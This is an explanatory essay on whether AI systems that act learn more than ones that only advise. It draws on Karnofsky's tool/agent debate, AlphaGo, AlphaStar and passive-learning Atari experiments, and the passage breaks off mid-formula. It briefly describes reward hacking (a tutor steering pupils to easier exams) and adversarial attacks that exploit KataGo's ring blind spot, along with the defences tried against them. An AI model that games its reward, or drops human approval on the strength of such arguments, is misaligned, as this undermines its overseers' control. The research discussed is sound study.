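# The data advantage of AI systems that act over systems that advise

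## The argument that acting systems learn more than advisory ones

An *acting system* is an AI system that carries out the actions it chooses without a person approving each one, such as a program that adjusts a building's cooling fans and pumps. An *advisory system*, such as a route planner, gives a prediction, an answer or a suggestion and leaves a person to decide what to do.

People have long argued that AI systems that act will learn more than systems that advise. An acting system leaves a record of its own choices and their results, and its developers can train it on that record. An advisory system, they argue, has only the record of what people did, and will fall behind. This matters for AI safety because some writers have proposed an advisory role as a way to keep people in control of powerful AI. If advisory systems learn less, anyone who relies on them for safety will have a less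 capable system, and the gap will grow as acting systems improve.

### A tool with a fixed dataset

Holden Karnofsky (2012) gave the advisory proposal a precise form in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was explaining why it did not plan to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

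Karnofsky described the agent and the tool each as a short set of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, "based on existing data set D". The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a user, including the likely effects of A and the other actions that would score well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to change the settings or ignore the answer. He thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software, and that a very intelligent tool would therefore be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

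On this definition, the tool's answers are as good as the agent's, because both apply the same calculation to the same data, D, and get the same A. But D changes, because once the agent executes A, a record of what happened can go into the next version of D.

Karnofsky did consider a related objection, that a tool would have to collect data to score its options and that collecting data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data, D, as fixed, perhaps with a small set of safe, pre-approved ways to fetch more. Where more data would help, the tool can recommend what to collect and explain why. Developers could later drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended. His tool can therefore learn from new data if people agree to gather it. He did not estimate how much slower or worse that arrangement would be.

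### The reply that agents choose their data

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that only advise would be considerably worse than those that act. Part of his case is economic. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of decisions. His larger claim is that agents will also be more intelligent, because the methods they use to choose actions also let them choose what to learn from.

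A simple case shows the possible gain. Suppose that items lie on a line from 0 to 1, and that every item below some unknown point is a "no" and every item above it is a "yes". A learner that receives labelled items at random needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the point to within ε. A learner that can pick which item to have labelled can start in the middle and halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, the first learner needs roughly a thousand labels and the second roughly ten. Gwern cites this kind of improvement for toy problems, but real problems seldom divide so neatly.

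Gwern also argues that records of human work leave out situations a system needs to learn from. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records contain few examples of what follows such mistakes, and a system that has learned only from those records may behave bizarrely in those situations. More of the same records will not help much, because "You need the right data, not more data." Random data would not help either. A dataset of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, because a grip takes a long sequence of well-judged movements. A system that can try its best sequence, observe the result and adjust can improve. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, which went from professional to superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself.

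The essay also offers what Gwern calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always choose to take no action except to communicate, and it then behaves exactly as a tool would. Let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, let G be the set open to an agent, and let V(s) be the value of following strategy s. Since G contains everything in T,

max V(s) over G ≥ max V(s) over T.

The best agent can therefore never be worse than the best tool, provided that two conditions Gwern sets are met. The agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting in environments where action does not help, and where action does help, it must have a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. He also grants that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that the two are equally intelligent.

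The argument depends heavily on these conditions. The inequality compares the best strategy available to an acting system with the best available to an advisory one, but a real learner has limited data and may pick a bad strategy from the larger set. The inequality also doesn't show how large any gap is. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, may need much more computation and can use data either more or less efficiently than tools, but he expects agents to win in the long run.

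Gwern's essay is also hard to apply to advisory systems because it defines "action" so broadly. The term includes which part of an image a network attends to, how long it computes, which examples it trains on, and even how its designers' software sets its architecture. A system can make all of these choices and still only give advice. Only the essay's shorter discussion of actions in an outside environment bears directly on whether a person should approve what the system does. Some critics add that most of a system's intelligence comes from prediction on static data anyway.

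### The claim that experience will outgrow human data

The argument took its current form in 2025, when David Silver, who played a central part in AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted that systems would soon learn mostly from experience. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they led to high reward and less likely when they did not. The reward is the number that scores an outcome during training. The training changes the policy, which is the rule (usually a neural network) that the system uses to choose an action in a situation.

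Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that human data cannot contain what no human yet knows, such as a new theorem. In their view, a system needs data that keeps improving as the system does, and they expect data from systems' own interactions to "dwarf" human data. Their main example is AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

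The thousandfold increase came in formal mathematics, which is an unusually favourable setting because the checker assesses proofs quickly and reliably, and a failed proof hurts nobody. In hospitals and on motorways, feedback is often slower and less reliable, and mistakes can injure people. Silver and Sutton accept part of this point, noting that physical experience takes time and that nobody can finish a drug trial overnight. They count the delay as a possible safety benefit.

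Silver and Sutton's account of reward is more useful for comparing actors with advisers. In much current training, an expert judges a system's proposed answer before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it caps performance, because the system cannot discover a strategy that the judge undervalues. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. Yet several of their examples are advisers. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and a recipe assistant from whether the user found the cake tasty. In each case, a person still decides whether to follow the advice.

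Both men have since founded companies on this view. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion, to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any system or simulator that a system must keep learning for as long as it operates. They also object that the weights of today's language models, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen once people start using the models. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea is right. The objection about frozen weights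 also applies to systems that act, since they learn nothing from their actions unless someone feeds the results back into their training.

### Four advantages

Testing the argument is easier with separate names for different kinds of data. *Own experience* consists of records of actions the learning system chose and their results. *On-policy data* is own experience produced by the same version of the policy that is now in training. *Logged human decisions* are a fixed record of situations, what people did in them and, sometimes, the results. Developers can use such a log for *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to copy demonstrated actions. *Offline learning* is the broader term for learning a policy from any fixed dataset, with no new actions during training. An offline method can try to do better than the people in the log, but its success depends on *coverage*, the extent to which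 the dataset contains the situations the new policy would meet and the actions it would choose.

Advocates of acting systems tend to bundle together four advantages that can come apart.

- New actions. An acting system can try something that nobody has tried before, and so obtain a result that no log contains. This advantage is large where coverage is poor and small where people have already tried most of the sensible options.

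- Correction of its own mistakes. A policy that copies people will sometimes err and land in a situation that the people avoided, where it has no example to copy. Suppose it errs once in a thousand steps and never recovers. Over a run of 100 steps it will spend about five steps, on average, in the wrong place, against a tenth of a step for a policy that recovers at once. In general the loss grows with the square of the length of the run. Practice in the situations that its own errors produce can teach the policy to recover.

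- Speed. A system that does not wait for approval may complete more trials in a day, and one that picks informative trials may need fewer of them.

- Exclusive data. A company whose system acts may end up with records that its rivals cannot buy or collect. Businesses often hope for a *data flywheel*, a loop in which use produces data, data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. A system may learn a great deal from its own actions and still give its owner no lasting lead, for instance if rivals can run the same trials in a simulator.

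Systems that learn from results are at risk of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a tutor rewarded for its pupils' grades might steer them towards easier exams. More experience does not fix this and can make it worse, because the system gets more practice at earning reward in this way.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's staff have handled 1,000 similar cases. They chose action A 980 times, and it succeeded 686 times, or 70%. They chose action B only 20 times, and it succeeded 16 times, or 80%. B's lead of 10 percentage points could easily be luck, because 20 trials are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The standard error of a success rate p after n trials is √(p(1−p)/n), which for B is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points.

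Suppose a system tries B in 200 more cases and B succeeds at the same rate. With 220 trials, the standard error falls to 2.7 points, and B's lead over A is more than three times the uncertainty in the comparison. At their old rate of choosing B in one case in fifty, the staff would need another 10,000 cases to produce those 200 trials. If they had never chosen B, nobody could learn how well it works from more logs of their choices, however many there were.

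If the staff saved B for easy cases, the 80% describes only those cases, and a longer log would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. A system that assigns B at random avoids this problem. A company with exclusive data on 2,200 trials of B would reduce its standard error to about 0.9 points, but a rival with 220 trials would usually make the same choice.

### Choice, outcome and approval

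This arithmetic applies whether a person or a machine tries B, as long as somebody records the result. Three separate questions matter here: who chose the actions in the data (the learning system or other people), whether the outcomes came back to the learner, and whether the system needed a person's approval before its choice took effect. Karnofsky's definition depends only on the third, while most of the benefits that Gwern, Silver and Sutton describe depend on the first two.

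An adviser can do well on both if people take its advice often enough. If the system in the example recommends B in 200 cases and the staff follow it in 180, recording each result, B will have 200 trials in all and a standard error of 2.8 points, against 2.7 for a system that needed no approval. If they follow it only 20 times, the error stays above 6 points. The adviser's figures assume that the staff do not refuse B in precisely the cases where it would fail.

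Statisticians have studied this situation as a variant of the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only that option's reward. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (2026) distinguishes the recommendation Z, which the learner controls, from the treatment X that actually takes place. The two may differ because a patient refuses the therapy or a clinician overrules the algorithm. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) analyses a version in which the learner observes both the treatment that took place and its outcome.

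Refusals can even be informative, because a doctor may know things about the patient that the algorithm does not. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) found in *Compliance-Aware Bandits* that a method using compliance records gained 8.9 extra survivals over random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best method that ignored them. They also warn that these records can mislead. An algorithm that learns only from the treatments patients took may never settle on the best one, so that its total shortfall keeps growing at a constant rate. This could happen if, for example, the patients who accept a treatment are healthier to begin with.

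A system that acts does not necessarily learn the results of its actions. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from the way users refine an agent's work, notes that agents now in use gather vast amounts of experience but have no automatic signal of whether a given action achieved what the user wanted. Such an agent chooses its actions and may need no approval, but it can still have less information about outcomes than an advisory system whose users report back.

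Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, is a well-informed adviser. Gwern points out in a footnote that it receives traffic and location data from its users' phones, that many drivers follow its routes without much thought, and that Google is doubtless running experiments on what it shows them. He suggests that it has effectively become an agent. It is simpler to say that Google Maps still advises, since the driver steers, but that its developers can learn from the results of its advice.

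Google's data centres offer a rare case of one company moving from advice to action on the same task. From 2016 an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings at around 40 percent of the energy used for cooling. Google then let the system control the equipment directly. According to DataCentreNews UK, operators had praised the recommendations for revealing better practices, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments. The system had already found settings that experienced staff had missed while it was only advising. By removing the approval step, Google reduced its operators' work and gained many more adjustments, each a possible source of data.

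## Go: human game records against self-play

The board game Go allows an unusually direct comparison between learning from human games and learning from self-play, because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built one champion program that started from human games and a later one that used none. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation.

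### AlphaGo started from human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how the original AlphaGo's training began with imitation learning. They trained a network on 30 million positions from games people had played on an online server, teaching it to predict the human player's move. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions held back from training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

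A copy of the network trained on human games was then trained further by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

AlphaGo also needed a "value network" to estimate who would win from a given position, and human game records were poor training data for it. Successive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Much of this gain probably came from having so many separate games.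 *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the human collection at 160,000 games.

Human data kept one advantage over self-play, in proposing moves for AlphaGo to examine as it searched through possible continuations. The human-trained network did this better than the self-play network, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 therefore used human games to propose moves and self-play to help judge them. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

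### AlphaGo Zero used only self-play

The next program began with the rules of Go and random play (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). For each position, its single network produced a probability p for every legal move and a forecast v of the game's result. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop.

1. Search. The program looks ahead from the current position through many simulated continuations, 1,600 for each move in the main three-day run. It spends most of them on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does.

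2. Play. The program picks its move according to π and continues in this way, playing both sides, until the game ends.

3. Label. The rules determine the winner. Every position in the game then receives a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

4. Train. The program adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The updated network guides the next round of searches.

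The quantity that training reduces is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small, which discourages memorising. If the network gives a move a 10% chance and the search raises it to 60%, training pushes the 10% upwards. The next search then starts from a better guess.

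AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than it after 36 hours, and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play. In a longer run, Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had defeated Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. This final Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

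The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because DeepMind made other changes too. Zero used one network instead of two, dropped the fast random playouts that AlphaGo used to judge positions, and made search part of training. For a closer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves. Yet the self-play program defeated the human-trained player within 24 hours of training, according to the passage of the paper quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). Prediction accuracy measures agreement with people, so a network scores lower whenever it prefers a better move than the one the professional played.

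*Learning to Play* attributes the speed of learning by self-play to a gradual rise in difficulty. A beginner program faces a beginner opponent, and the games get harder only as both improve. A network trained on expert games has to go from no knowledge to advanced play in one step. The textbook also reports that AlphaGo Zero's rating drops by around 2,000 Elo points without search, so much of its strength comes from looking ahead, which requires the exact rules of the game.

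A program can learn from games that other programs played. Andy Okun, reporting from the 2017 summit in Wuzhen, China, where Ke Jie lost, wrote that Master's networks had trained on a database of its predecessors' self-play games. Master's rating was roughly 4,800, about a thousand points above AlphaGo Lee's. Other improvements contributed to that gain, but the self-play records were clearly useful.

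### Human replays alone in StarCraft II

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a program could play StarCraft II by learning from human records without any practice. In this video game, two players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's earlier StarCraft program, AlphaStar, had learned first from human replays and then from its own games. Mathieu and colleagues allowed only the replays, using 1.4 million games by players in the top 22% of the rankings, more than 30 years of play in total. They could run games to measure a program's strength, but not to train it.

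| Program | What it learned from | Elo | Wins against the built-in bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copying human moves | 1380 | 88% |
| Offline actor-critic | Human moves and game results | 1548 | 98% |
| MuZero Supervised with search | Human moves and game results, with lookahead during play | 1578 | 95% |
| Best imitation-only AlphaStar | Copying human moves, then those in top games | 1545 | 94% |
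| AlphaStar Final | The same, followed by its own games | 2968 | 100% |

The best offline programs won 90 to 93% of their games against a comparable version of the original imitation-trained AlphaStar, so learning from the results of the human games as well as the moves clearly improved on copying. AlphaStar Final was still 1,390 rating points ahead of the best of them, a gap at which the weaker side would be expected to win about one game in 3,000. But it also used several orders of magnitude more computing power and separate networks for the game's three factions, so learning from its own games may not account for the whole gap.

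The failed methods help explain why practice matters. StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so even millions of replays cover them poorly, and an offline learner can overestimate actions that nobody in the data took. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, never won a game against the built-in bot. The successful methods estimated how well the human players' style would do from each position, then made a limited improvement on it.

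Mathieu and colleagues also tried training the network on the results of its own searches, much as Zero did. The policy soon collapsed to a few actions with inflated values. In Go, each round of training brought new games, and the program would lose some of them by playing moves it had overrated. This is stronger evidence for the value of a system's own experience than the difference in ratings, because a similar method worked with new games and failed without them.

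The imitation program did nearly as well with a tenth of the replays as with all of them. When Mathieu and colleagues kept only games by the highest-ranked players, about 2% of the data, the win rate against the bot fell from 84% to 65%. Training on all the games and then on the top players' games raised it to 89%. Offline learning has gone further in some other games. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) reports human-level play from replays of people's online battles.

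### What the rules of Go supply

DeepMind could simulate Go perfectly using only computing power. The program could play millions of games at once, and even terrible moves harmed nobody. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games had been a one-minute trial in the real world, running them one after another would have taken 55 years.

The rules also determine with certainty who won. Winning is the whole purpose of the game, so the reward measured exactly what the designers wanted. Chess and the Japanese game shogi share these features, and DeepMind applied a general version of the method to both in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Few practical tasks have these features. A driving simulator, for instance, can only approximate how other drivers will react.

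The same conditions prevented self-play from giving DeepMind exclusive data. Anyone who knows the rules can generate more games, and other groups soon built superhuman programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo. KataGo's main early training run took 19 days. Rivals could build such programs without DeepMind's games, though they needed computing power and patience. *Learning to Play* notes that reproducing Zero's results requires a great deal of tuning.

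### Trained by acting, used for advice

During self-play, a Go program acts in the full sense because it chooses every move without anyone's approval and receives the result. This happens in a simulator before anyone uses the program, and its developers can then decide separately whether it should act or advise.

Many people now use these programs as advisers. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's developer, describes the program as a tool for reviewing moves. It shows promising moves and estimated chances of winning, and the player decides what to learn from them. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that professionals train with such programs daily. They measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to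 2026. This dependence peaked in 2016–2019, after AlphaGo's victories, and the increase brought human play closer to that of the programs. But the increase began around 2008, so AlphaGo cannot be the only cause.

A Go program trained by self-play has learned the same amount whether people use it to review games or enter it in tournaments. Conversely, the imitation programs in StarCraft II play whole games without anyone's approval, although people chose every action in their training data. Go therefore supports the claim that a learner gains from trying its own actions, but it gives no reason to remove human approval when people use the finished system. An adviser could fall behind if it needed data from real use that only an actor could collect, but in Go, self-play can supply that data.

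### Gaps in self-play

A program that plays only itself sees only the positions that its own style of play produces, which can be a serious limitation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the adversary captures it.

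The same trick worked against other superhuman programs, and people could learn it. In one game from *Human games*, a collection from the project, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo. He had studied the adversary's games beforehand but had no computer help during play.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). "Visits" are the simulated continuations a program examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

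- Adding examples of the attack. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the ring trick. KataGo then stopped losing to the original adversary. After further training, costing 8% as much computing as the defence, the adversary won 92% of games. A later adversary won 56% against a May 2024 version of KataGo that used 65,536 visits.

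- Repeated rounds of attack and defence. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, yet a new one, trained with less than 5% of its computing, won 81% of games at 512 visits. That adversary's win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training did give some protection.

- A different kind of network. KataGo's network processes the board in small overlapping patches, which might have made large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with another design, a vision transformer, and it lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary even at 65,536 visits.

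With the network design largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent with the same strength and habits gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions, and both sides can share a mistake that neither ever exploits. More self-play won't necessarily correct it. People, by contrast, can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring trick. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods that find such strategies automatically.

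KataGo also has milder gaps. Its *Extra Networks* page warns that the official networks start to "behave nonsensically" on boards more than 30 lines wide, and offers a version that a volunteer trained for months to play on them. People have also helped by choosing positions for KataGo to practise from. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm's blog, describes how KataGo's training on one very hard Go problem began from positions in people's attempted solutions, because the problem involved large fights and unusual shapes that modern programs misjudge. The developers let KataGo learn the best moves by playing on from each position, without giving it the moves that people thought best.

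## Atari: two learners, one of which acts

The champion Go programs differed in design and computing power as well as in their data, so their results cannot show how much a learner gains just from choosing its own actions. A cleaner test gives two identical learners the same experience but lets only one choose the actions. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein ran a test like this with pairs of kittens. One kitten walked in a harness while a mechanism carried the other along the same path in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements properly by sight.

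In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran a similar experiment with programs that play Atari games such as Pong and Space Invaders.

### The tandem experiment

Each program uses a neural network to estimate the value of every action it could take. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. After each move it stores the situation, the action, the reward r and the next situation s′. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards the target

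r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next situation and γ is a discount just below 1. Suppose that γ is 0.99, the move earned a reward of 1 and the best next action has an estimated value of 10. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10, or 10.9. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the network's own estimates help to set the targets for its other estimates. (The programs in this experiment used a variant, Double DQN, in which an older copy of the network supplies the value of the next action.)

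Ostrovski and colleagues gave two networks the same design but different random starting weights. The "active" agent played the game, and a store held its latest million moves. Both networks trained on the same batches from this store, in the same order, but the "passive" agent contributed no moves to it. After each of 200 rounds of training, the researchers let both agents play alone for 500,000 steps to measure their skill, but kept these games out of the training data. The passive agent therefore acted a great deal without needing approval for its moves, but it learned nothing from the results. Both agents trained on recorded outcomes, and the only difference in their training was that the active agent had chosen the actions.

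Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues found the same effect in simpler control tasks and with a more advanced learning program. Pong was an exception, probably because it has only three actions and a wrong move often has no lasting consequence. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of stored situations, on average. Some of these disagreements must have been harmless, since several actions often work equally well. But in about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the error grew as training continued.

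In a "forked" version of the experiment, the researchers copied a partly trained player and stopped the original from learning. The original went on playing, and the copy trained on its games. The copy started with the same weights and had unlimited data from a player as good as itself, but its play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the researchers froze the store of a million moves and trained the copy on that, its play declined more slowly. Those moves came from many successive versions of the player, so they included a wider range of actions.

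### Errors that only acting exposes

A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate is likely to pick one it has overrated. Suppose one action is worth 10, and the learner has enough data to estimate it accurately. Ten other actions are each worth 9, but the data contain few examples of them, so each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The chance that at least one of the ten has an estimate of 11 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. The learner will almost certainly choose a worse action, even though its estimates are correct on average.

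If the learner acts, it takes the overrated action, receives a reward of about 9, and lowers its estimate from 11. It then tries the next overrated action, and continues until the best action has the highest estimate. Occasional random moves reveal actions it has underrated. A passive learner never takes the overrated action, so its estimate can stay at 11 indefinitely.

The active agent's data contain tests of this kind, but mostly of actions that the active agent overrated. A network with different starting weights makes different mistakes. Even in the forked version, where both networks begin with the same mistakes, the copy's estimates for rarely chosen actions can drift as it trains on the original's usual moves, and the copy cannot test these new errors.

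A single overrated action can also distort other estimates. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, describes how the inflated value feeds into the target for the previous action. With a discount of 0.99, an excess of 2 in one situation adds 1.98 to the target in the previous one. Training then makes the policy favour the overrated action, which may lead the game into situations that the data barely cover. Further mistakes are likely there, much as errors compound when a program copies human driving.

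An adviser is in the passive agent's position only if nobody follows its advice or nobody records what happens.

### Three suspected causes

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three explanations for the passive agent's failure: bootstrapping, the distribution of the data, and the way neural networks generalise. They ran most of the detailed tests on four games.

One experiment tested bootstrapping by giving the passive agent the active agent's targets throughout training. This stopped the passive agent from overestimating values relative to the active one, but closed only a small part of the performance gap. Another experiment trained a forked copy to predict the total reward that followed each recorded move, which involves no bootstrapping. The copy's predictions for the recorded moves were accurate, but its play still collapsed. Bootstrapping therefore makes the errors larger but does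 not seem to be their main source.

The distribution of the data mattered more. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's. Making the games less predictable, by sometimes repeating the previous move in place of the chosen one, had little effect. The researchers had expected this, because the repeated moves should not bring new actions into the data. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so its lower score was not due to too little training.

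The third explanation is that a network generalises badly to situations and actions missing from its data. Training it on common actions also changes its estimates for rare ones, because it doesn't store a separate entry for each situation and action as a table would. Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent share some of the active network's layers and train only the rest. The fewer layers it trained, the better it played, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final layer. They also varied the networks' width and depth, but the paper's main text and appendix report opposite trends, so that test is largely inconclusive. They conclude that the passive agent fails mainly because of poor data coverage combined with the network's tendency to generalise wrongly where data are scarce.

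### How much of its own data a learner needs

Ostrovski and colleagues next let both agents play, stored each agent's data separately, and trained the passive agent on a mixture of the two. Much of the gap between the agents disappeared when 10 to 20% of the mixture was the passive agent's own data, and the whole gap disappeared when half of it was.

The 10% figure understates how much the agent had acted, because it could draw that tenth from a full store of its own games. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) used a single shared store, and the passive agent played only 10% of the games in it. Across 55 Atari games, it still did much worse than the active one. The gap narrowed when the passive agent played a larger share.

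Lin and colleagues also tried to get more out of the small share of data that each agent generated itself. In groups of ten agents that pooled their data, they drew at least half of each agent's training examples from its own games. This did not help, apparently because an agent needs new experience of its own and can't make up for it by repeating the little it has.

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem test with a program that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions. Passive agents generally did worse than active ones across 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics, where learning a model might be expected to help them because a simulated robot moves the same way whoever controls it. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places on its route appeared in the data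 a median of 650 times each. A passive agent with the same full record strayed into places that appeared a median of 54.5 times, where its model was less reliable.

Adding 10% self-collected data restored the passive agent's performance. Chen and colleagues then let the agent collect data only when its model predicted its own runs much less accurately than the stored ones, and the average share of self-collected data fell to 5.67%. The agent acted more than this figure suggests, because it excludes the regular test runs used to measure the model's errors.

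Passive agents did worse when trained on the later, more expert half of the active agent's record, because expert play covers fewer situations. They did better when trained on data from an agent that had deliberately sought out unfamiliar situations, although on two difficult tasks pure exploration produced too little relevant experience. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone recording expert demonstrations also record some exploration.

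These results also bear on whether acting produces exclusive data. A company that obtained a rival's complete records would probably still need some experience of its own, but perhaps not much.

### Success with a complete record

A passive learner can do very well if its record is large and varied enough. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents on 60 Atari games and saved every move, about 50 million per agent. They then trained new networks on these records without any new play. The table shows the new networks' results on a scale where random play scores 0% and the fully trained original agent scores 100%.

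| Offline method | Median score | Games in which it beat the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original DQN method | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN with a newer optimiser | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM, which trains on random mixtures of value estimates | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

The original method did worse offline than when it had gathered the data itself, which fits the tandem result. Better methods learned more from the same data than the agent that had gathered it. They did have some help from acting, because the offline networks got worse if they trained for too long, and Agarwal and colleagues used test games to decide when to stop.

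Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the amount of data. Their passive agent drew on a million moves at a time, against 50 million in the complete record. Agarwal and colleagues found that a random tenth of the record, about 5 million moves, was enough to roughly match the original agent in most of the five games they tested. Performance fell drastically with a hundredth. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave their passive agent a larger store of moves, it fell behind more slowly but still ended up well behind. QR-DQN, a better algorithm, did not reliably close the gap either. As the passive learner, it matched the active agent in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but did worse than the standard passive learner in the other two games.

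The variety of the record probably mattered too. It ran from the agent's clumsy first games to its best ones, so it included many mistakes and their consequences. Copying the recorded moves worked poorly because so many were bad, but methods that used the rewards could learn from bad play. Even when Agarwal and colleagues used only the first tenth of the record, in most games the offline methods outperformed the best player in that portion.

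Random play would not have produced such a record. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) notes that random players never reach the later stages of games such as Frostbite and Hero, so the researchers used a learning agent to collect their data. Agarwal and colleagues' offline learners did not need to act because they had the complete record of another program that had acted, made mistakes and improved. Records of skilled people at work seldom have that range. Agarwal and colleagues published their record, so anyone can use it.

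### What newer offline methods have changed

Many later methods deal with overrated actions by being deliberately pessimistic about actions that the data do not contain. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used example, adds a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)],

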